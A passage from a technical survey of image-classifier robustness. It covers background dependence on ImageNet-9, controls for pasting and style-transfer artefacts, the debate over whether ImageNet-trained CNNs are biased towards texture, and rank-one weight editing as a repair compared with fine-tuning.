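| Classifier | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Lost with same-class background | BG-gap |
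|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| MobileNet, all of ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 13.6 |

The Mixed-Same pictures show that the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes depends on backgrounds more than twice as much as the other ResNet-50, which has more trouble with pasted pictures in general. Comparing only the original pictures with the random-background ones would miss this difference, because the two classifiers lose almost the same amount, 19.9 and 20.7 points.

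The accuracy lost with a same-class background reflects the change of background as well as any artefacts. A dog may have moved from a sofa to a lawn, for example. The BG-gap combines the harm done by a mismatched background with the loss of the help that a matching one can give the classifier.

In Xiao and colleagues' main comparison of ten classifiers, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on nine classes. They could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training images barely changed it.

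One experiment tests the measure itself. A classifier trained on Mixed-Rand pictures should not learn to rely on the background, because the background in those pictures carries no information about the class. Its accuracy was 71.3 percent on Mixed-Same and 71.5 percent on Mixed-Rand, so the gap almost disappeared, as it should if the measure works. Its accuracy was also only about 2 points higher on original pictures than on pasted ones, probably because it was trained on pasted pictures.

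Xiao and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on backgrounds alone were about 40 to 50 percent accurate, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When they tried many backgrounds with each object, at least one made a classifier output the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5 percent of the objects. The rate for a typical background would be lower.

The estimate that a classifier needs the background for about 35 percent of the pictures is probably too high. It includes every picture that the classifier got right in the original but wrong with a random background, without subtracting errors caused by the pasting itself. A classifier trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures had an accuracy of 86.0 percent on unaltered pictures, 73.8 percent with backgrounds from the same class (Mixed-Same), and 53.6 percent with backgrounds from random classes (Mixed-Rand). More than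 a third of the loss therefore occurred even when the background came from the right class.

### Newer measurements on ImageNet-9

Some recent models depend less on backgrounds. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a model pre-trained on unlabelled pictures. The paper's own model, which selects the region that shows the object and classifies only that region, had a gap of 2.4 points. The smaller DINOv2 model lost 11 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand, 5 of them already on Mixed-Same. Pasting therefore still accounts for a large part of the total loss for stronger models.

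Ignoring the accuracy lost through pasting can even change which model looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests three image encoders by training a simple classifier on each one's output. The table gives the accuracy losses relative to the original pictures and the resulting BG-gaps.

| Encoder | Loss on Mixed-Same | Loss on Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |
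| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |

LeVLJEPA loses the least accuracy on random backgrounds, but SigLIP has the smallest BG-gap. The two models differ too little to show which depends less on backgrounds. LeVLJEPA's apparent advantage comes from handling pasted images better.

The comparison is more precise if both pictures show the same cut-out. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures that have the same object at the same position and size. It also uses a version with no natural background, to test whether a result depends on the particular replacement background.

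### Other ways to control for editing

An even simpler control is to paste the object back where it came from. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with 800 COCO objects before testing classifiers on new backgrounds. The new picture should look like the original, so a change in accuracy suggests that the processing affected the classifier. Li excluded a classifier if its number of correct answers changed by more than eight (one percentage point). Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another.

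As Li acknowledges, this control limits only the net change in correct answers. A classifier that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others would pass, even though the processing changed its answers on 100 pictures. Pasting an object back into its original picture also hides some artefacts. A rim of green pixels around a horse can't be seen against the original grass but is obvious on snow, so a classifier could pass the check and still be affected by the rim in the real test.

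Li changed the edges of the cut-outs to test whether a thin rim caused most of the errors. The hardest combination of objects and backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points on average. The drop was 6.2 points with blurred edges and 6.8 with one pixel trimmed from the cut-outs. If the rim had caused most of the errors, these changes should have had a larger effect.

Another option is to compare pasted pictures only with each other. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Across 35 models, average accuracy was 14.5 points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most closely related ones. Both groups contain pasted objects, so any accuracy lost to pasting cancels out if the loss is the same in each. Bersch et al. warn against treating the gap between pasted and original pictures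 as part of this decline.

Accuracy might differ between related and unrelated backgrounds for other reasons, for example if the objects on unrelated backgrounds happened to be smaller. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties, such as size, position and the complexity of the outline, and found that none varied much with how related the background was. But some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and after they adjusted for this, for the background and for the object's size and position, the decline in accuracy shrank to 9.9 points. They also measured jumps in brightness and colour at the edges of 30,000 pasted pictures, and including these measurements hardly changed the result.

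A tester can check a generative image editor for side effects by asking it to make no change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for 500 examples. The editor either removes an object from a picture or is told to preserve it, and the paper measures how much a vision-language model's behaviour shifts in each case. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the average shift was 0.138 after a removal and about 0.079 after an instruction to preserve, a difference of 0.060. The removal clearly had its own effect, but the editor's side effects were too large to ignore, since the shift without a removal was more than half as large as the shift with one.

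### Subtracting the cost of the edit

For a snowy road, the closest equivalent of Mixed-Same is to restyle the road with a picture of different asphalt. The mask and network are the same, but the road still looks like a road.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 80 of 100 photographs of racing cars. It is right on 74 after the asphalt edit and on 60 after the snow edit. The control edit costs 6 points and the snow edit 20:

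$$\underbrace{80-60}_{\text{snow edit: }20}=\underbrace{80-74}_{\text{control edit: }6}+\underbrace{74-60}_{\text{remainder: }14}$$

At most 14 of the 20 points are then due to the snow, assuming that the processing does at least as much damage in the snow edit as in the control and that the effects of the processing and the snow are additive. The processing may well do more damage in the snow edit, because a badly placed mask leaves a more visible rim between white snow and a dark tyre than between two kinds of asphalt. In that case, the snow accounts for fewer than 14 points.

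The two effects may also overlap. This invented table shows what happened to the 80 photographs that the classifier originally got right, assuming that the other 20 stayed wrong throughout:

| | Right after snow edit | Wrong after snow edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right after control edit | 59 | 15 |
| Wrong after control edit | 1 | 5 |

The classifier mislabels five photographs after each of the two edits. The processing alone was enough to cause these errors, but real snow might have caused them too. If so, the subtraction underestimates the effect of snow, and a perfect snow edit could lower accuracy by more than 14 points. The control can't show whether this is the case, because every snowy picture has also been processed.

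The remainder is also uncertain because the sample is small. Fifteen answers change from right to wrong between the control and the snow edit, and one changes from wrong to right. The standard error for matched pairs is 3.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 21 points.

Self-restyling, which uses the photograph as its own style image, is a weaker control than restyling with different asphalt because it introduces no new colours or grain. Using both would help explain a drop in accuracy. If self-restyling lowers accuracy by 1 point and different asphalt lowers it by 6, the classifier is mainly sensitive to changes in the road's texture, even when the road still looks ordinary. If both lower it by 6, traces left by the style-transfer network are the more likely cause.

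### Is the picture plausible enough to matter?

Plausibility matters most when the aim is to predict how often a classifier will fail in use, for example in winter. The best check for that purpose is whether the same failures occur on real photographs.

People can rate how realistic the images look, and the makers of some diffusion-based suites use human checks to filter theirs. But an image that looks realistic is not necessarily a valid test. At zero style, the COCO photographs looked only subtly different, yet the models' average score on them fell by 42 percent. Ratings are more useful for catching obvious mistakes, such as snow on a windscreen, than for showing that an image is safe to use.

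A program can estimate plausibility by counting how often two things appear together in real photographs, but this can be misleading too. In Li's test, the largest drop for any kind of object came from aeroplanes pasted onto buildings. Buildings appear in 37 percent of COCO's aeroplane photographs, but a building there may be a terminal in the distance. In the pasted pictures, buildings fill almost the whole background, so the count makes these pictures seem more natural than they are.

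The altered images can also misrepresent the relative sizes of objects. Li scaled every cut-out so that its longer side measured 134 pixels, which makes a cat as long as a train. Bersch and colleagues also gave different kinds of objects similar sizes. Comparisons between backgrounds can still be fair, because the object is equally out of scale on all of them. But accuracy on these images poorly predicts accuracy on real photographs, where a classifier may use size as a clue.

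## What the tests show about how classifiers decide

The 2021 tests showed that standard classifiers depended on things next to the object, much more for some classes than for others. When Santurkar and colleagues changed the look of grass, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25 percent on croquet balls but did not fall on collies. VGG and ResNet date from the mid-2010s, so the results describe classifiers of that time, not the strongest current ones.

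### Grass, trees and wedding dresses

The table gives the clearest examples. The drops are probably percentage points.

| Classifier | Class | Concept changed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Croquet ball | Grass | 25% |
| VGG16 | Collie | Grass | None |
| VGG16 | Three-toed sloth | Trees | Less than 5% |
| ResNet-50 | Three-toed sloth | Trees | More than 30% |

Grass probably matters for croquet balls because it helps to distinguish them from other balls. It hardly helps to distinguish a collie from other dogs, which also stand on grass. If grass and the rest of the picture are independent pieces of evidence, then for a class $a$ and a similar class $b$

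$$\frac{P(a\mid\text{grass, rest})}{P(b\mid\text{grass, rest})}=\frac{P(\text{grass}\mid a)}{P(\text{grass}\mid b)}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{rest})}{P(b\mid\text{rest})}$$

Suppose 90 percent of croquet-ball pictures contain grass, but only 5 percent of ping-pong-ball pictures do. Seeing grass then multiplies the odds of "croquet ball" over "ping-pong ball" by 18. If 60 percent of collie pictures and 60 percent of Shetland sheepdog pictures contain grass, the factor is 1, and grass doesn't help tell the two breeds apart. A collie also fills more of the picture than a ball, so when the grass changes, more of the image still shows the object.

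Santurkar and colleagues found that other background concepts, such as sea and sand, had large effects too. Classifiers also depended on objects that often appear with the main one: a dress (normally the bride's) for "groom", the person holding the fish for "tench", and the road for "racing car".

Some of these effects are modest. Changing the person lowered VGG16's accuracy on tench by less than 10 points. For racing cars, road had the fourth-largest effect, after car, truck and motorcycle, and no concept caused a drop of much more than 15 points. The groom example is a debatable case of a spurious correlation, because without a bride or other signs of a wedding, a person might also call him a man in a suit.

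The concept labels in such results may be wrong. The chart for tench lists "banana" and "bird" among the concepts that matter. Bananas are unlikely to be common in fishing photographs, and COCO has a class for bananas but none for fish, so the segmentation model probably labelled some of the fish as bananas. The drop would then come from restyling the tench itself.

The two ImageNet classifiers differed most strikingly on trees. Chance may explain part of the gap for sloths, since each class has only 50 test photographs and Santurkar and colleagues picked this example from many. But among the 20 classes in which trees are most common, ResNet-50's second-largest drop in accuracy was for the indri, a lemur that also lives in trees, while VGG16 lost little accuracy on either animal. A real difference between the classifiers is therefore more likely, although ResNet-50 may have learned to link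 these animals with trees for reasons unrelated to its design. Training the same design several times would show how much the result varies.

### Reading results by concept, class and style

A tester can use the same table of drops to answer different questions by changing what is kept fixed. Comparing classes for one concept, such as grass, shows which classes it matters for. Comparing concepts for one class, such as groom, shows what the classifier uses to recognise that class. Comparing styles shows which kinds of change cause the largest drops.

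Averages can hide all of these differences. This invented example shows the drop in percentage points after restyling grass:

| Class | Snow | Graffiti | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croquet ball | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Collie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

The overall average of 12.5 points doesn't match the result for either class. A tester who saw only this number might try to make the classifier less dependent on grass for every class, including collies, where the change isn't needed.

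Effects like these are even harder to see in ordinary test accuracy. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, 50 of them of croquet balls. If all 50 contained grass, a 25-point drop in accuracy on them would mean 12 or 13 more errors and lower overall accuracy by only 0.025 points. Similarly, the two-point difference in overall accuracy between VGG16 and ResNet-50 doesn't show that one of them is far more sensitive to trees in pictures of sloths.

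Santurkar and colleagues found that, across concepts, graffiti and autumn colours lowered accuracy more than wooden or metallic textures did. The style can also matter for a single concept. Giving plants a floral style lowered accuracy on damselflies, insects similar to dragonflies, by 15 percent more than a snowy style did.

Both edits removed the plants' normal look, so the classifier's dependence on that look can't by itself explain the difference. The floral style may have changed the pictures more, or made the classifier more likely to predict another insect common on flowers. To interpret the drop, a tester needs to know whether it came from removing the old texture or adding the new one.

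### A cat with the skin of an elephant

An earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), directly tested how classifiers respond to objects with the texture of a different class, using style transfer to make the images. Its best-known picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

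The experiment covered 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only those that all four networks classified correctly. They combined the objects and textures into 1,280 images using the slow optimisation method of Gatys and colleagues. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. VGG and ResNet are CNNs.

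People took the same test in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. Participants then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. The study involved 97 people across all its experiments.

The main measure was the share of answers that followed shape. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, it is

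$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. They also tested the networks on silhouettes and outline drawings, which remove texture. The networks did much worse than people on these, but that result was harder to interpret because drawings look very different from the photographs the networks had trained on.

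A further experiment showed that the bias comes from training and is not an unavoidable property of the design. Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet with randomly chosen paintings, using AdaIN, so that texture no longer indicated the class. They measured how often the correct label was among a ResNet-50's five most probable answers:

| Training images | Tested on ordinary ImageNet (%) | Tested on restyled ImageNet (%) |
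|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| Restyled ImageNet | 82.6 | 79.0 |

The network's shape share rose from 22 to 81 percent after training on restyled images. The restyled pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most objects, but a network trained on ordinary photographs had not learned to use it. A classifier may likewise fail on the altered images in the 2021 suite because it has never trained on anything similar, even if they still contain the information it needs.

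### Were the conflicting images a fair test?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the conclusion and raised three objections to the experiment:

- The "texture" images also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair's outline.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture.
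- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The last objection applies only to the human result. If the icons biased people's answers, they could have exaggerated the gap between people and networks, but they can't explain why the networks usually classified images by texture.

The images were also hard to recognise, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty with 88 participants in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the conflicting images but only 0.29 for the textures.

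CNNs' answers also often matched neither shape nor texture. When Kim and colleagues let the networks choose among all their usual labels, 4 percent of answers matched the shape, 21 percent matched the texture, and about three quarters matched neither. The shape share leaves out this last group, so it describes a minority of the networks' unrestricted responses. Restricting the choice to the experiment's categories raised the shape figure to 20 percent and the texture figure to 30 percent, partly because it replaced answers such as "rabbit" with the most probable category still available.

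A ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent. Kim and colleagues therefore measured each cue separately, with new images that show shape or texture in as pure a form as possible. If the correct label is in place $r_i$ on the network's ranked list of answers for image $i$, its sensitivity to the cue over $N$ images is

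$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct label scores 1 if the classifier ranks it first and one half if it ranks it second. On this measure, texture accounted for 49 percent of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with a texture share of 77 percent in the test with conflicting images.

However, the new figure depends on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues picked ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. They wanted the shape and texture cues to be similarly strong, so a result close to one half may partly reflect how they built the test. The result is good evidence that a ResNet-50 can use shape when the shape is clear, but weaker evidence about how often it does so in ordinary photographs.

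### What happens when texture or shape disappears?

A network may follow texture when the cues conflict but still need shape to classify an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and tested 20 people on the same pictures. The participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

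Burgert and colleagues disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as a wheel or an ear, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces by averaging nearby pixels of similar colour but mostly preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

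The table shows each model's remaining accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and can combine information from all of them at every layer. The CLIP model has the same type of image network but learned from images paired with text.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
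|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three quarters when the small parts were out of place. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 percent depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebra, guacamole and stone wall, where texture is an obvious clue.

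Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. A result about ImageNet classifiers therefore may not apply to a classifier of crops or skin lesions.

The comparison's main weakness is that the two edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 percent of the shape. A larger drop in performance after shuffling could therefore mean that the network depends more on shape, or simply that shuffling removed more useful information. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates straight seams between the pieces. These seams could also lower performance, even if the network didn't rely on the original arrangement.

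In an older study, Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that only uses patches of up to 33 by 33 pixels and cannot combine them into a larger shape. The correct label was among its five most probable answers for 86.4 percent of ImageNet photographs. The pieces in the 6 by 6 grid are slightly larger, about 37 pixels across, so they should contain enough information to classify many pictures. The basic ResNet-50 may have failed because it depends on how the pieces fit together, but interference from the seams is also a serious possibility.

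### A reply that matches the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair by measuring how much each edit reduces the differences between categories. Without using a trained classifier, they describe each picture with a fixed set of numbers that record its patterns at several scales and positions. Categories are easy to separate if, for example, pictures of cats have similar numbers to each other and very different ones from pictures of cars.

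For the original pictures, let $J_{\text{clean}}$ be the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. Let $J_{\text{edited}}$ be the same ratio after an edit. The damage is then

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an edit lowers the ratio from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which weakens texture, and of a warp that bends the picture and so distorts shape. They then compared blurred and warped pictures with similar SDI values.

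When blurring and warping damaged the images equally, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring. Jiang and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, at least with these edits.

However, they changed both the edits and the method of comparison. They replaced the shuffled grid with a warp, which leaves no seams, and used a Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter as the texture edit. Even at one fixed setting, without matching, four of the five CNNs lost more from the blur than from the warp. The new edits may therefore explain much of the reversal. Applying the SDI to the shuffled and filtered pictures would show how much of it comes from the matching.

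Blurring also removes more than texture. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements, it reduced one of the two shape scores to 57 percent of its original value. One weakness of the SDI is that it depends on the chosen description of the pictures. Jiang and colleagues also fitted that description to the same 800 images they used to calculate the original ratio, which probably makes the categories look easier to separate than they are.

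The dispute is partly about where texture ends and shape begins. A single blade of grass has a shape, but many blades together form a texture, and blurring the image damages both. The experiments more firmly support a narrower conclusion, that older ImageNet-trained CNNs depend heavily on small-scale detail and that disrupting it reduces their accuracy much more than people's.

The 2021 suite doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Style transfer changes the fine texture of the grass and many of its small contours at once, so a drop in performance can't show which of them the classifier used. It would be safer to report that the classifier depends on the "look" of the grass than to report that it depends on the "texture".

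### Newer training and image-text models

Modern training reduces the sensitivity considerably. In Burgert and colleagues' test, it raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained after local shuffling from 27.6 to 61.8 percent, without changing the model's design. The 2021 suite used classifiers with standard training, so the accuracy drops it measured may be larger than those of a ResNet-50 with modern training.

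CLIP came closest to people, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text encourages a more human-like use of images. The evidence for this is limited. DeiT retained 73.0 percent of its accuracy after local shuffling, only about three points less than CLIP, and a gap that small could easily be chance with 800 pictures. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, CLIP retained 85.2 percent of its accuracy after blurring, less than BEiTv2 (86.6 percent) and DeiT3 (93.5 percent), two transformers without CLIP's image-text training.

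Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. On their images, all six models relied significantly more on shape than on texture. The older conflicting images gave a clear result for only one of the three OpenCLIP models. Since DINOv2 also relied more on shape, image-text training can't be the only way to produce this preference.

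Results for CLIP and OpenCLIP, which don't write answers, are only indirect evidence about the systems that people now use to ask questions about photographs. Those systems often connect a similar image network to a language model, which could add other errors, such as answering from what is usually true instead of what the photograph shows.

### New textures on the object alone

In her master's thesis, Gaisina addressed one of the objections to the conflicting images. Her sam2aug pipeline changes only the object, so the new texture no longer covers the background. She took textures from peacock feathers, tiger fur, zebra stripes, chain mail and honeycomb, which all correspond to ImageNet classes, so the test had a definite "texture answer" as well as a "shape answer".

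Gaisina made four versions of the images. One replaces everything inside the object's outline with the new texture. Another adds the object's edges back on top. The remaining two use style transfer, one with the slow optimisation method and the other with AdaIN. She then sorted the answers of two ResNets and two vision transformers into shape, texture and other.

Predictions mostly followed texture, but more of them followed shape when the image preserved or emphasised the object's structure. This suggests that texture spreading into the background was not the only reason for the earlier result. A single number for texture bias is also unreliable, because the share of predictions that follow texture depends on how the texture is applied.

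The five textures are among the most distinctive in ImageNet. Zebra stripes are a much stronger clue to a class than the paint on a car, so the results probably overstate how often a typical texture would determine the answer. The separate count of "other" answers is still useful because it shows how often the classifier could not recognise the altered object.

### Three explanations for a drop

If a classifier fails to recognise croquet balls after the grass is changed to gravel, it may have relied on the look of grass, or it may associate gravel with another class. It may also have failed simply because the edited picture was so unlike its training photographs. Editing artefacts may also have caused the failure, which a control edit can test.

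The class scores that softmax converts into probabilities help to separate these explanations. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_r$ the score of the class that overtakes it, with $z'_y$ and $z'_r$ for the scores after the edit. The correct class's lead shrinks by

$$(z_y-z_r)-(z'_y-z'_r)=\underbrace{(z_y-z'_y)}_{\text{lost by the correct class}}+\underbrace{(z'_r-z_r)}_{\text{gained by the other class}}$$

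These invented scores show two errors that look the same in an accuracy figure:

| Edit | Score of correct class | Score of other class |
|---|---|---|
| Croquet ball, grass to gravel | 9 → 6 | Ping-pong ball: 7 → 7 |
| Racing car, road to snow | 9 → 8 | Snowmobile: 5 → 9 |

In both cases the wrong class ends one point ahead. The croquet ball score falls, while most of the change for the racing car comes from the snow raising the snowmobile score. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a tester should first subtract the average over all classes from each score.

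A fall in the correct class's score can mean either that the classifier depended on grass or that the picture was unfamiliar. Further edits can help to distinguish them:

| Test | Depends on grass | New texture points to another class | Picture is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use several different styles | Similar drop with each | Wrong answers change with the style | Larger drop with stranger styles |
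| Count the wrong answers | Mostly similar objects | Mostly classes linked to the style | Many unrelated classes |
| Restyle an equally large area without grass | Little or no drop | Same wrong answers | Similar drop |
| Make another floor look like grass | "Croquet ball" score rises | No rise expected | No rise expected |

The last test is probably the most informative. An unfamiliar picture might lower many scores, but unfamiliarity would not explain a rise in the "croquet ball" score specifically when a wooden floor is turned green. Finding no rise is weaker evidence than finding one, because the edited floor may not resemble grass closely enough to affect the classifier.

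The 2021 results include a partial control for unfamiliarity. VGG16's accuracy on collies did not fall when Santurkar and colleagues restyled the grass, so restyled grass does not disrupt the classifier in every picture. This makes dependence on grass a more plausible explanation for the croquet ball results. However, a small ball may be easier to miss in an unfamiliar picture than a large dog, so a better control would compare croquet balls with equally small objects that appear on many surfaces.

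A tester could also make the new texture familiar by giving the classifier extra training on pictures of other classes with restyled grass. If accuracy on croquet balls still falls by 25 points afterwards, unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the cause. A recovery in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might have taught the classifier to ignore grass altogether.

More than one explanation can apply to the same class. The drop in damselfly accuracy shared by the snowy and floral styles could occur because the classifier depends on the plants or because the pictures are unfamiliar. The additional 15 percent drop under the floral style needs a separate explanation. If most of the extra errors were "bee" or "butterfly", the flowers probably led the classifier to choose those classes. If those extra errors were spread over many unrelated classes, the floral style may have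 changed the pictures more than the snowy style did.

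## Using the suite to test repairs

After finding that restyled grass makes a classifier miss croquet balls, the next step is to repair the classifier. Santurkar and colleagues built their pipeline to test repairs that need only a few example images and carry over to other classes. For example, a repair made using images of cars with wooden wheels should also help the classifier recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels.

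### A layer as a memory

The repair treats each layer of the network as a memory. At every position in the picture, the layer receives a list of numbers (the key) and outputs another list (the value), which later layers use to classify the picture. In the simplest case, the layer multiplies the key $k$ by a table of weights $W$, so the value is $v=Wk$.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, used this idea to edit image generators. They could make a generator draw trees instead of domes by changing the weights of one layer. Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers. They start with a photograph of a car and a version of it with wooden wheels. The key $k^*$ is the layer's input for the wooden wheel, and the value $v^*$ is its output for the ordinary wheel in the original. The new weights $W'$ should satisfy $W'k^*=v^*$, so that later layers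 receive the same input for a wooden wheel as for an ordinary one.

Many different tables of weights would do this. The smallest change that works is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{\lVert k^*\rVert^2}$$

*SALVE* (2025) uses this formula on the last layer of a ResNet-18 to stop it predicting a chosen class. The change to the weights has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The row determines which keys the change affects, and the column determines how their values change.

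Suppose a key has two numbers, one for roundness and one for wood grain, and the layer has a single output for "wheel", with weights of 1 and −0.5. An ordinary wheel with the key (2, 0) gets a value of 2, but a wooden wheel with the key (2, 2) gets only 1. The formula changes the weights to 1.25 and −0.25. The wooden wheel now gets 2, as intended, but the ordinary wheel's value also rises, to 2.5.

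To reduce such side effects, the method takes into account which other keys the layer usually receives. Let $C=\sum_k kk^\top$, where the sum runs over keys from ordinary pictures. The change that corrects $k^*$ while disturbing the values of those other keys as little as possible is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Suppose roundness is common in ordinary pictures and wood grain is rare, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new weights are then 1.05 and −0.05. The wooden wheel still gets 2, and the ordinary wheel gets 2.1 instead of 2.5, because the edit mostly changes how the layer responds to wood grain.

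A real layer also contains non-linear steps, and a wheel covers many positions, so one formula can't give the exact answer. Instead, a program searches for the best rank-one change:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\left\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\right\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions $(i,j)$ that the wheel covers, $f$ is the layer's full calculation, and $d$ is the one direction that best summarises the wheel's keys. The search adjusts only $\Lambda$, a column vector with one entry per output channel. If there are several example pairs, $S$ includes the wheel's positions in all of them. Each edit takes a little more than a minute.

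### How fine-tuning differs

The usual way to repair a classifier is fine-tuning, or training it further on labelled examples of the new situation. Santurkar and colleagues compared their edit with local fine-tuning, which changes the weights of one layer, and global fine-tuning, which changes that layer and all later ones. Both minimise the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

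Editing changes what one layer outputs for the wheel and doesn't use class labels, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to label the whole image "car". Fine-tuning can therefore succeed on its examples by raising the "car" score for anything that looks wooden, which would make errors on scooters with wooden wheels more likely.

Santurkar and colleagues tested three ways to repair a CLIP model that labelled household objects as iPods when they had a note with the word "iPod" stuck to them. They made each repair with a single example, such as a teapot with the note, and tested it on six objects. Editing corrected all the errors. Local fine-tuning left three of the objects labelled as iPods. Global fine-tuning removed the iPod labels, but the model then called a vase with the note a teapot and became much less accurate on ordinary photographs of iPods.

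The comparison between editing and fine-tuning is not completely even, because editing had information about ordinary pictures that fine-tuning lacked. Santurkar and colleagues calculated $C$ using keys from the entire test set, without labels. A stronger baseline would fine-tune on the same examples and penalize changes to the classifier's output on those unlabelled pictures.

### Testing a repair on other classes

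For each concept-style pair, such as wheel and wooden, Santurkar and colleagues randomly chose one class to supply the examples, usually three or ten. They tested the repaired classifier on other altered pictures of that class and on altered pictures of every other class that contains the concept.

They also varied the style image. For example, they used one of the three pictures of wood to texture the repair examples and held out the other two for testing. If a repair works only with the first picture, the classifier has probably learned that picture's texture rather than wood texture in general.

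*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers (2024)* lists three requirements for an edit. It should correct the example, extend to similar cases, and leave unrelated cases alone. The tests on other classes and held-out styles address the second requirement. For the third, Santurkar and colleagues rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by more than 0.25 percent. If every setting exceeded the limit, they left the classifier unedited.

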